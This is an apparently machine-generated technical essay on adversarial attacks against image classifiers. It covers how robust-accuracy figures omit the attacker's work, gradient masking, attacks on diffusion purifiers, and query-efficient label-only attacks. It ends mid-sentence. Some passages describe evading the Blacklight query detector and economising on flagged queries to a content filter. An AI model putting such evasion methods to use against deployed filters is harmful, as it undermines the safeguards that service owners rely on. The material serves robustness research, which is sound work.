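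Researchers have proved that finding adversarial examples takes little computation for some types of network. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one step is enough with high probability when the weights are random. The change needed is about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of input values, or 1.8% for d = 3,072. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for networks with more layers. It also notes that a geometric argument for why adversarial examples are so common "does not explain why they can be found so easily", so even for random networks, existence and ease of search needed separate proofs.

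The data can also make the search easy. Garg and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that applies when an input's values are statistically independent and distance is the number of values changed. Attackers can then find adversarial examples in polynomial time by changing only a small share of the values.

These findings support the premise that adversarial examples for ordinary networks, when they exist, usually take little computation to find. If that is true, an exact robust accuracy of 70% implies that most of the other 30% of inputs are easy to attack. But the evidence for the premise comes from running attacks and from proofs about particular types of network and data, not from exact robust accuracy.

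The premise also fails for some networks that contain no cryptography. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to make mistakes that attacks would miss, in order to catch verifiers that issue false certificates. For each network, they picked ten inputs and a random point near the edge of the ball around each. They trained the network to misclassify those points by a small margin, and used adversarial training to make it correct elsewhere in the balls. Of the 260 planted errors, 206 survived both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or 5 million gradient steps per input. Exact robust accuracy counts all 206 inputs as failures.

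The errors were hard to find because they occupied so little space. In one network with 25 input values and a ball of radius 0.5, changing each value by an average of 0.00026 was enough to make the classifier right again. A region that small in every direction would fill about 10^-82 of the ball. Zhou and colleagues used synthetic data with at most 75 values per input, so their results don't show that such errors are common in image classifiers. A version of the benchmark is still used in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

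Unlike in the hash example, there is no argument that every attack on these networks must take a lot of computation. Several verifiers, which can rule out parts of the ball instead of only following gradients, found some of the 206 errors within a 100-second limit but missed most of them.

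## What a measured robust-accuracy figure records about the attack behind it

Evaluators rarely know a large network's exact robust accuracy, so the figures in papers and on leaderboards come from attacks that ran for a limited time. These figures carry some information about attacker work, even if exact figures carry none, but only about the attacks that the evaluator ran. The percentage doesn't show how much work those attacks took.

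### What a surviving image records

Suppose an evaluator runs one attack for at most B gradient steps per image. Write s(x) for the number of steps this attack needs to fool the classifier on x, and let s(x) be infinite if it never succeeds. Measured robust accuracy is then

M(B) = (1/N) × number of inputs xᵢ with s(xᵢ) > B

For each surviving image, the evaluator learns only that s(x) is larger than B. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Similarly, when a medical trial ends after two years, researchers don't know how much longer the surviving patients will live. A 70% survival rate means little without the length of the trial, and 70% robust accuracy after 20 attack steps is much weaker evidence than 70% after 20,000.

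An image survives every attack if its perturbation ball contains no adversarial example. Like any measured accuracy, M(B) is only an upper bound on the exact robust accuracy, and it can fall when the evaluator raises B or changes the attack. When evaluators run several attacks, Carlini and colleagues advise them to count an image as surviving only if every attack fails on it, which gives the lowest upper bound those attacks can support.

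A robust-accuracy figure omits the attacker's work, but a reader who knows which attack was used can partly infer it. For example, AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so a RobustBench score implies a maximum number of steps per image. The score doesn't show how many steps the successful attacks needed.

### Convergence tests

Evaluators choose B by checking whether the attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the success rate against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the steps to see whether the rate rises. In 2019, they reported that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converged within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, though one earlier study had needed a million steps.

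If a step of size 1 moves each value by 1/255, crossing the ball from one side to the other takes 16 steps, and an attack that changes direction along the way needs several times as many. The number of steps needed generally grows in proportion to ε and shrinks as the steps get larger, but it also depends on the defence. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), continuing an attack to 180 steps and adding a 100-step restart lowered one defence's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15. The test used only 20 web-shop pages, so the 15-point figure is imprecise, with an interval from 2.5 to 30 points. Still, the shorter attack had nearly converged on the first defence but probably not on the second.

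A plateau in an attack's success curve shows only that this attack has stopped improving. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) gives the example of a cipher that moves every letter forward by 13 places, which anyone can break by moving the letters back. If the defender switches to 14 places, the old attack fails however often someone repeats it, so its success curve is flat. Moving the letters back by 14 places breaks the new cipher with no more work than the old attack took.

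Gradient attacks level off for less obvious reasons. The search may get stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the classifier is still right. The loss function may also be the wrong one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe losses whose highest point need not be an adversarial example, so an attack can fail even if it finds that point. Or the adversarial region may be too small for the search to find, as with the planted errors in SoundnessBench.

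### Gradient masking

A classifier masks its gradients when they don't point usefully towards its adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They identified three causes and found a way around each:

- Some defences use operations that have no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique is known as BPDA.
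- Others add randomness, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation, or EOT.
- A third group runs the input through a long loop of computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the search in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

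Within each paper's perturbation budget, these attacks reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. The attacks used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. Carlini and colleagues report spending five times as long rewriting the defences' code as evaluating it.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking. A single-step attack may beat an iterative one, for instance, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or the attack may fail even with an unlimited budget. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence can show none of these signs and still be unsound, because the signs don't cover every kind of masking. Other researchers had begun to treat their absence as proof that a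 defence was sound. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it nontrivial to work out whether a defence has raised accuracy or "merely increased attack difficulty".

### More computation or a better attack

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences, although the designers had already tested almost all of them with attacks adapted to the defence. For one defence, which trains several networks to make diverse predictions, the team reported the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each change to the attack, while keeping the budget at 0.01.

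| Attack | Gradient steps per image, at most | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original PGD, with steps of ε/10 | 10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 10 | 26% |
| More steps | 250 | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 750 | 7% |
| A different attack on the survivors | 850 | 0% |

Ten steps of ε/10 add up to exactly ε, so in the original attack a value starting at the centre could reach the edge of the ball only if every step went in the same direction. Increasing the step size took no extra computation and accounted for 22 of the 48 points. Running 75 times as many steps accounted for another 19, and the last 7 came from an attack that didn't exist when the defence was published. The split depends on the order of the changes, because 250 of the smaller steps would probably have found many of the same adversarial examples.

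Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump, so the gradient is nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small perturbations at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. This takes at least 2 million forward passes per image, which would cost about 11 cents on a network the size of WideResNet-28-10, at the chip speed and rent assumed earlier. The attack improved through a better method that needed a lot of computation to work.

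The original evaluation of a defence called EMPIR reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 after 40 PGD steps. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the averaged predictions of EMPIR's three networks for 100 steps and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller budget of 0.031. Every perturbation allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so exact robust accuracy at 0.1 can't be above 1.5% on the same images.

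### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a defence that feeds noisy copies of an image at several resolutions to one network and combines predictions from several of its layers. The combining function, CrossMax, rescales each layer's scores and uses the third-highest score for each class. The defence looked promising partly because attacks with no limit on the perturbation produced recognisable features of the target class, as they do on robust models.

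Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the attack from the original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found one only 60% of the time. Unlike a plateau, this test can show that an attack misses adversarial examples, because the evaluator knows in advance that they exist.

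They then trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
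| More draws, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21.4 points, came from changing the attack's design to search on a copy of the model that averages the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, then submit the resulting images to the real model. The last row combines a new loss with up to 400 steps and 100 random draws per step, or up to 40,000 gradients per image, so it doesn't show how much of its drop was due to computation.

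A second attack separates the two more clearly. With 100 steps and 100 draws per step, it left 16.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Starting the search in a larger ball, with a radius of 3ε, then 2ε, and finally ε, lowered this to 15.3%, and raising the total to 1,000 steps lowered it further to 13.8%. Ten times the computation therefore lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, less than the spread of about 2.5 points between repeated runs. The larger ball was allowed because ε limits only the images the attacker submits, not those it considers during the search.

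An earlier version of the same evaluation accidentally allowed changes that exceeded the perturbation budget. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output, so the final changes could be ten times too large. The corrected version saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program. Without such a check, a lower accuracy may reflect a larger perturbation budget instead of a better attack.

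### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an input, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. As evidence against gradient masking, the paper reported that a black-box attack did worse than AutoAttack. But Carlini and colleagues had noted in 2019 that gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomised models, so this test couldn't rule out masking.

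Computing the full gradient of DiffPure takes a lot of memory because it has to pass back through dozens of denoising steps. Early evaluations approximated it, including those in the original paper and in Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) computed it in full by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. They ran 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws each on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%, compared with 71.29% under the original paper's attack and 51.13% under Lee and Kim's. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so the attack had plateaued.

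This evaluation ran the denoising network 400,000 times per image (200 × 20 × 100 denoising steps). Li and colleagues also tested a version of DiffPure that adds no randomness while denoising and works with fewer steps. The table gives its measured accuracy and the number of network runs the same attack would need.

| Denoising steps | Network runs per attacked image | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
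| 100 | 400,000 | 41.21% |
| 10 | 40,000 | 41.02% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 42.16% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 41.41% |

The accuracies differ by about as much as repeated measurements do, and a reader who saw only these percentages could not tell that the work needed to obtain them differed by a factor of 100.

Attacking a purifier can be expensive. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful attack on a purifier with nine denoising steps, but the attack processed only 16 images a day on each A100 chip. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $3 per image, compared with 2 cents for the longer attack on RobustBench's top-ranked CIFAR-10 network.

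The setting of 200 steps and 20 draws has since become common, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses it because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of purifiers. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) trace part of the problem to errors in the gradient computations of all the earlier implementations they checked. Extra steps would not have fixed these errors. Once they corrected the errors, AutoAttack did much better than the earlier attacks had, even when they tested each altered image only once.

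Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a specially designed attack helps. *DiffHammer* (Wang, 2024) reports that an attack tailored to purification is effective within 10 to 30 steps, far fewer than the 200 in common use. Kassis and colleagues found that such tailoring made attacks worse than ordinary ones with correct gradients. Both papers attribute the improvement to a better attack rather than a longer one.

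The accuracy below 17.19% that Kassis and colleagues report also depends on a different definition of success. They purified each altered image several times and counted the attack as successful if any of the results was misclassified. If an altered image fools the classifier on 10% of random draws, the probability that at least one of ten submissions succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This test is realistic when attackers can resubmit an image, but the figure isn't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' 45.83%.

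Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, changed the attacker's access instead. In their test at 8/255, a purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% when the attack averaged its gradients over random draws. When the attack and the test used the same fixed random numbers, accuracy fell to 23.7%. They regard 23.7% as the purifier's real robustness and attribute the extra accuracy under the other attacks to masking. However, a defender who draws fresh noise for every input never gives the attacker those numbers, and the rules Athalye and colleagues used also withhold them. The 23.7% is an upper bound for the purifier with fixed noise, and an attack on the randomised version may not be able to lower accuracy that far.

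The averaged gradient attack's changes had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of the attack that knew the noise. Yuezhang and Wei predict that averaging over many more draws would bring the first attack closer to the second. Li and colleagues saw no gain from doubling the draws from 20 to 40, but that is a small range, and Kassis and colleagues' software can use up to 128.

Kassis and colleagues also report an accuracy near 0% under an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, and *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under the same attack. The attack limits how different the image looks, not the size of each pixel's change, so the allowed set is not the ball of radius 8/255. The result shows a serious weakness in the defence, but it doesn't lower the bound on accuracy at 8/255.

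*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks have also got past defences for language models.

### Adversarially trained models

Zhang and colleagues write that all defences without a proof have eventually been broken, except those based on adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, reducing its accuracy to 47% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and concluded that this didn't invalidate the original claims. Later networks have held up similarly. The further attack on RobustBench's second-ranked network lowered its robust accuracy by only about 2 points, and Scionis and colleagues' combination of attacks gave nearly the same result as AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget.

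Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that measured robust accuracy won't fall sharply under a stronger attack. The k-Winners-Take-All network whose robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% was adversarially trained. If the attack used in training fails because the gradients are masked, the network learns to resist only that weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

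When different research groups have attacked a model in different ways and its measured robust accuracy has barely changed, the exact robust accuracy is more likely to be close to the measured figure. This is better evidence than a plateau in the results of a single attack, because different attacks are less likely to share a flaw. But it only indicates how many images have adversarial examples, not how hard those examples are to find.

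## How the work needed changes with the budget, and defences that change only one

A larger perturbation budget often reduces attacker work, because it gives the attacker more images to choose from when looking for one that the classifier gets wrong. The size of the reduction depends on the classifier and on what the attacker can see of it.

### The work curve

The function w(ε, ρ) gives the work that the best known attack needs to fool a classifier on a share ρ of the inputs the classifier originally got right, given a budget of ε and a fixed kind of access. The work curve plots w against ε for one value of ρ.

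The curve can't rise as ε grows, because an attack that succeeds within 4/255 also counts as a success at 8/255. Some attacks perform worse when they search a larger ball, but the attacker can still search the smaller one.

The curve is infinite at any budget where too few inputs have an adversarial example to reach the target success rate. Of the ten test images in the earlier example, the classifier got nine right, and four of those had an adversarial example within 8/255. The curve for 50% success is therefore infinite until the budget reaches 9/255, where a fifth image becomes vulnerable. The attack success rate against the certified network on RobustBench can't exceed 28% at 8/255, so its curve for 30% success is infinite at every budget up to 8/255.

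Everywhere else the curve is finite, because an attacker could in principle try every image in the ball, but the work needed may still be far more than any attacker could do. Exact robust accuracy determines where the curve becomes finite but not its height beyond that point, as the hash example showed.

If the unit of work stays the same, giving an attacker more access cannot raise the curve, because an attacker who has the network's parameters can compute the answers to their own queries. A published curve is an upper bound on the work needed because it is based on the best *known* attack, and it falls when someone invents a better attack.

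### One table read in both directions

The clearest measured curves come from attackers who see only the label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts from a misclassified image, such as the original blended with heavy noise. A binary search moves this image towards the original until it is only just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The attack then tries about 100 small random changes to this image and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads deeper into the wrong region. It steps in that direction and repeats the process, using more random changes each round.

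They compared this attack with two older ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that a 20-layer network classified correctly. The table gives the median ℓ∞ distance of the adversarial examples, converted to units of 1/255.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 32.6 | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 4.8 | 18.6 | 1.3 |

Each row gives the median distance after a fixed number of queries, which is also a point on the curve for 50% success. If the median distance after 1,000 queries is 5.9/255, an attacker with a budget of 5.9/255 fools the classifier on half of the images within 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump's curve passes through 1,000 queries at 5.9/255, 5,000 at 2.0/255 and 20,000 at 1.3/255. The curve gets steeper as the budget shrinks. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries cuts the distance by a factor of 2.9, but going from 5,000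 to 20,000 cuts it by a factor of only 1.6.

We can also fix the distance and see how success changes with the number of queries. Within 8/255, HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of the images after 1,000 queries, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. The network's exact robust accuracy was the same in both cases, because the network, the images and the budget were the same.

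Attackers who see confidence scores as well as labels have more information to use. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) describes an attack that searches a discrete set of changes instead of estimating gradients. It took far fewer queries than several earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Newer attacks

Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a starting pattern from the original image's frequencies without any queries, then flip patches of it. They tested the attack on 200 ImageNet photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.05. RayS and ADBA are earlier attacks in the same family.

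| Queries allowed | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

RayS took about 200 queries to reach 50% success, ADBA took just over 100, and the new attack took fewer than 50.

In the same experiment, HopSkipJump had only a 21% success rate after 5,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which reported a median distance of 0.017 on ImageNet after the same number of queries, also with a 50-layer ResNet. With that median, well over half of the attacks should have succeeded within 0.05. Liu and colleagues changed the attack's settings to suit very small numbers of queries, which may explain part of the difference. A work curve requires the best known attack run at its best settings, and papers that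 introduce a rival attack don't always use those settings for the existing one.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, measured the average ℓ2 distances that attacks on Inception-v4 reached on 1,000 ImageNet images. HopSkipJump reached 11.65 after 10,000 queries, and their own attack reached 9.30. When guided by two substitute networks, their attack reached 9.91 after 2,000 queries and 3.05 after 10,000, so most of the gain came from the substitutes. Spread evenly over an image's 268,203 values, a distance of 3.05 changes each value by about 1.5/255.

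Photographs of the class an attacker wants the classifier to predict also help the attack. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies targeted attacks, in which the classifier has to give one particular wrong label. Its attack distorts a photograph of the target class in various ways and tests each version with one query to see whether it points towards that class. Within 5,000 queries at a budget of 0.03, the attack succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images with one such photograph and 91.1% with ten.

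### Queries at several budgets

Liu and colleagues also varied the budget while attacking an adversarially trained ImageNet network with up to 1,000 queries per image. The last column is calculated from their results, assuming that every failed attack used all 1,000 queries.

| Budget ε | Success rate | Median queries, successes only | Mean queries, successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
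|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 27.0% | 110 | 162 | 2,870 |
| 0.05 | 48.5% | 90 | 191 | 1,250 |
| 0.08 | 73.0% | 48 | 121 | 490 |
| 0.10 | 86.5% | 33 | 82 | 240 |

The mean over successes rises from 162 to 191 queries between the two smallest budgets because at 0.05 the attack also succeeds on harder images that counted as failures at 0.03, and those take more queries. This doesn't contradict the rule that the work curve can't rise, since the two means cover different images. When failures are included, the work per success falls at every step, by a factor of 12 overall. Papers on black-box attacks often report mean queries over successes alone, which can make a better attack look worse.

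### The curve with full access

For an ordinary network under white-box attack, the work needed to attack a single image usually drops from infinity almost to its lowest level within a narrow range of budgets. Marro and Lombardi's quick attacks, for example, came close to the minimal distance in a small fraction of the time needed to find the exact minimum. Work is therefore high only for an attacker whose budget barely exceeds the minimal distance. Beyond that range, a larger budget saves little work, because a few hundred gradient steps were already enough. Meyers reports from large-scale experiments that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, which gives them a computational advantage over defenders.

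An attacker without access to the model's internals must do more work to reach the same distance. Chen and colleagues cite white-box targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.014. Their label-only attack needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to come close. On ImageNet, the targeted version couldn't match white-box attacks even with 25,000 queries.

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) place black-box and white-box access at two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries. Their attacker has unlimited computation and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but doesn't know which examples the classifier was trained on. The query complexity of an attack is the smallest number of queries that lets this attacker cause at least half as many errors as someone who knows the classifier completely, for at least 99% of training sets.

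An attacker provably needs many queries to cause nearly all of the errors that full knowledge would allow when the classifier's boundary is hard to predict from the learning algorithm alone. One example is a classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest training example. On a simple task with points on two parallel lines, the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples nearby, so learning about one part reveals almost nothing about the rest.

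These queries are fixed work, because the attacker makes them all in advance and then has to alter every later input without making any more. The counts for HopSkipJump and its successors are marginal work, the queries needed for each additional input. A classifier could require a lot of one kind of work and little of the other.

### Density

The work a search takes depends partly on how common errors are inside the ball. If the classifier gets a fraction v of the ball wrong, each random guess succeeds with probability v, and the attacker needs 1/v guesses on average, whatever the radius. In the hash example, v is 2^-k at every budget from 1/255 upwards, so the attacker needs about 2^k guesses at all of those budgets.

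Random guessing can become harder when the ball grows. Doubling the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^3072, so a small region of misclassified inputs already inside it fills a fraction 2^3072 times smaller. The work needed still doesn't rise, because the attacker can keep guessing in the smaller ball.

With a linear classifier, we can calculate the density. The earlier example has 3,072 weights of 1 and an input whose values are all 0.01, so the weighted sum is 30.72. The classifier errs when that sum drops below zero. If every input value changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the change in the sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 32ε. We can calculate the values in the table from this mean and standard deviation.

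| Budget ε | Fraction of the ball that is wrong | Average random guesses | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | No guess succeeds | No attack succeeds |
| 0.02 | Below 10^-500 | Over 10^500 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 8 × 10^-7 | 1.3 million | 1 |
| 0.32 | 0.13% | 740 | 1 |
| 0.48 | 2.3% | 44 | 1 |

Once the budget is large enough for an error to exist, increasing it further doesn't change the work needed by an attacker with gradients, but it reduces the work of blind guessing by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Label-only attacks fall in between because they use queries to estimate the direction that a gradient would give directly. The density of errors alone determines the work only when the attacker has no information to guide the search, as with the hash function.

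### Adversarial sparsity

Estimating v directly is hopeless when it is as small as 10^-500. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose an indirect measure called adversarial sparsity. For ℓ∞ budgets, they consider only the corners of the ball, where every value has moved up or down by the full ε. They pick a corner at random and put the image's values in a random order. The attacker may then change the direction of only the first m values. Sparsity is the smallest m for which the attacker can succeed, averaged over many random corners. A high value means that adversarial examples are rare. For ℓ2 budgets, the measure is the angle between a random direction and the nearest adversarial one.

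Olivier and Raj estimate it by running a version of PGD that resets the forbidden values after each step, and using a binary search to find m. They repeat this for 100 random corners per image. They include only images that have an adversarial example, because otherwise there is nothing to count.

If the adversarial corners are scattered at random, sparsity gives an estimate of their density. Suppose k of the 2^n corners are adversarial. Freeing m values gives the attacker 2^m corners to choose from, and on average k × 2^m / 2^n of these are adversarial. That average reaches one when m = n − log₂ k, so a sparsity of 57 would mean that about one corner in 2^57 is adversarial.

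At a budget of 8/255, an undefended CIFAR-10 network had a sparsity of 56.8, compared with 202 to 277 for adversarially trained networks. Three of the trained networks had the same measured robust accuracy, 57.5%, but sparsities of 209, 227 and 230. If the formula is taken literally, adversarial corners are about two million times rarer for the network at 230 than for the one at 209.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Even for randomly scattered corners, the paper proves only that average sparsity lies between a quarter of n − log₂ k and slightly more than n − log₂ k. A sparsity of 209 is therefore compatible with densities from 2^-207 down to 2^-836, and the ranges for the three models overlap. Each model's average also covers a different set of images. Olivier and Raj found that models with higher ℓ∞ robust accuracy often had lower sparsity, and suggest that training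 first fixes the images with the fewest adversarial examples, leaving those with many.

Sparsity is not very informative about white-box work, since PGD had already fooled all three models on the images in question. It is more useful for assessing weak defences. Compressing each image as a JPEG left the undefended network's accuracy under attack at 0%, but raised its ℓ∞ sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9. Smoothing the image raised it to 77.7. Neither defence raised ℓ2 sparsity. The defences seem to have removed many ℓ∞ adversarial examples but left some for every image tested, so robust accuracy does not reflect the reduction.

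### What a defence changes

Adversarial training moves adversarial examples further from the original inputs, so it changes exact robust accuracy and shifts the whole work curve towards larger budgets. Yuan and colleagues ran their targeted attack on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at a budget of 0.03.

| Queries allowed | Success, undefended | Success, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
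| 500 | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 31.3% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 69.5% | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 81.0% | 5.7% |

The table can't show how much of the drop comes from errors that no longer exist and how much from errors that are harder to find. White-box gradient attacks on similar networks also fail on many images, which suggests that a good part of the drop comes from errors that no longer exist.

Gradient masking leaves adversarial examples in place but makes them harder to find using gradients. Chen and colleagues attacked an MNIST network protected by defensive distillation, which masks gradients, using a method that sees only the network's predicted labels. Within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000. Because the attack never uses the network's gradients, the defence barely slowed it down.

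Limits on queries also leave exact robust accuracy unchanged. If the owner of the undefended ResNet-50 allowed 100 queries per image instead of 1,000, the success rate of Liu and colleagues' attack at a budget of 0.05 would fall from 97.5% to 66.0%, but the network would still be wrong on the same images. The limit also would not stop an attacker who finds an adversarial example on a substitute network and submits it once.

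### Detecting an attack by its queries

A query-based attack has to submit many slightly different versions of one image, which an ordinary user has no reason to do. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that computes a short fingerprint of every query and looks for fingerprints that match too closely. In the original tests, it often caught attacks after a handful of queries, although they needed several thousand to succeed. The designers also simulated attackers who could estimate gradients perfectly from their queries. The detector caught all of the attackers that imitated one white-box method and 81% of those that imitated PGD. The designers described it as highly robust to attackers who adapt.

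Liu and colleagues tested the detector Blacklight with a limit of 100 queries per image. It detected five earlier attacks every time and another 95% of the time, on average within 11 queries. It also detected their own attack more than three-quarters of the time. They then added random noise to the attack's search directions to make its queries less alike. The detection rate fell to 0%, and the attack succeeded on 41% to 43% of images. Without the detector, it had succeeded on 44.5% to 48% of images with the same type of network and number of queries, at a budget of 0.05. If the budget was the same in both tests, evading the detector lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. An earlier randomised attack also evaded Blacklight, but it used larger perturbations and far more queries.

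Blacklight made some attacks impractical only while attackers used methods that sent near-identical queries. It didn't change which images the classifier gets wrong, so a new method that avoided detection could still find adversarial examples. A defence that left no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget would also have worked against the new method.

When a filter for forbidden content flags an image, the sender may lose their account, but an image that passes has no consequences. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr therefore argued in 2023 that attackers of such systems should count only the flagged queries instead of the total.

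Counting all queries and counting only flagged ones can favour different methods. Suppose an attacker wants to find the boundary between flagged and unflagged images along a line, to within a thousandth of its length. A binary search takes 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. Moving along the line from the unflagged end in steps of a thousandth takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last is flagged. If each query costs a tenth of a cent and each flagged query loses an account worth $1, the binary search costs about $5 and the slower search about $1.50. The slower search would also trigger a detector that responds only to flagged images once, instead of about 5 times.

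### Is white-box work too small to report?

One could object that, when the attacker has full access to the model, attacking an ordinary CIFAR-10 network takes so little work that reporting it seems pointless, and only the perturbation budget distinguishes one defence from another.

Adversarially trained networks take little white-box work to attack wherever adversarial examples exist, so ranking them by fractions of a cent would be of little use. But a low figure still shows that the defence relies entirely on having few adversarial examples, not on making them hard to find. We also can't assume the figure is low without measuring it. The attack on a nine-step purifier cost about $3 per image, and 5 million gradient steps per input failed to find most of the errors planted in SoundnessBench.

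Many deployed classifiers don't offer full access. Xu and colleagues point out that commercial vision services and biometric systems often return only a final decision. For their owners, the relevant measure of an attacker's work is the number of queries. In the experiments above, this ranges from a few dozen to tens of thousands, depending on the attack, the perturbation budget and the classifier.

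Attacks on some commercial services needed few queries. Liu and colleagues attacked four image-labelling services, run by Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, with a budget of 0.05. One version of their attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, with a median of 21 to 23 queries per success. At a budget of 0.1, it succeeded on at least 97% of the images for every service, with a median of 15 to 17 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries per image would hardly have affected these attacks, and the owners could learn that only by measuring the attacker's work.

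## A robustness statement that gives both budget and work

An owner who has measured attacker work at several perturbation budgets needs to report the results in a form others can compare. A two-axis statement gives the attack success rate for each stated pair of budget and work, along with the test conditions needed to interpret those rates.

### What the statement contains

A complete statement has seven parts:

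- The task and the clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right.
- The allowed set. With a perturbation budget, this means ε, the distance measure and the scale of the input values.
- The attacker's access, such as full knowledge of the network or only the labels it returns.
- The work per input and its unit, and whether the figure includes the fixed work of developing the attack.
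- The attack success rate at each pair of budget and work.
- The attacks that the evaluator tried, how the evaluator adapted them to the defence, and the date of the last test.
- The share of test inputs that a verifier certifies at each budget.

For a single pair, all of this fits into one sentence:

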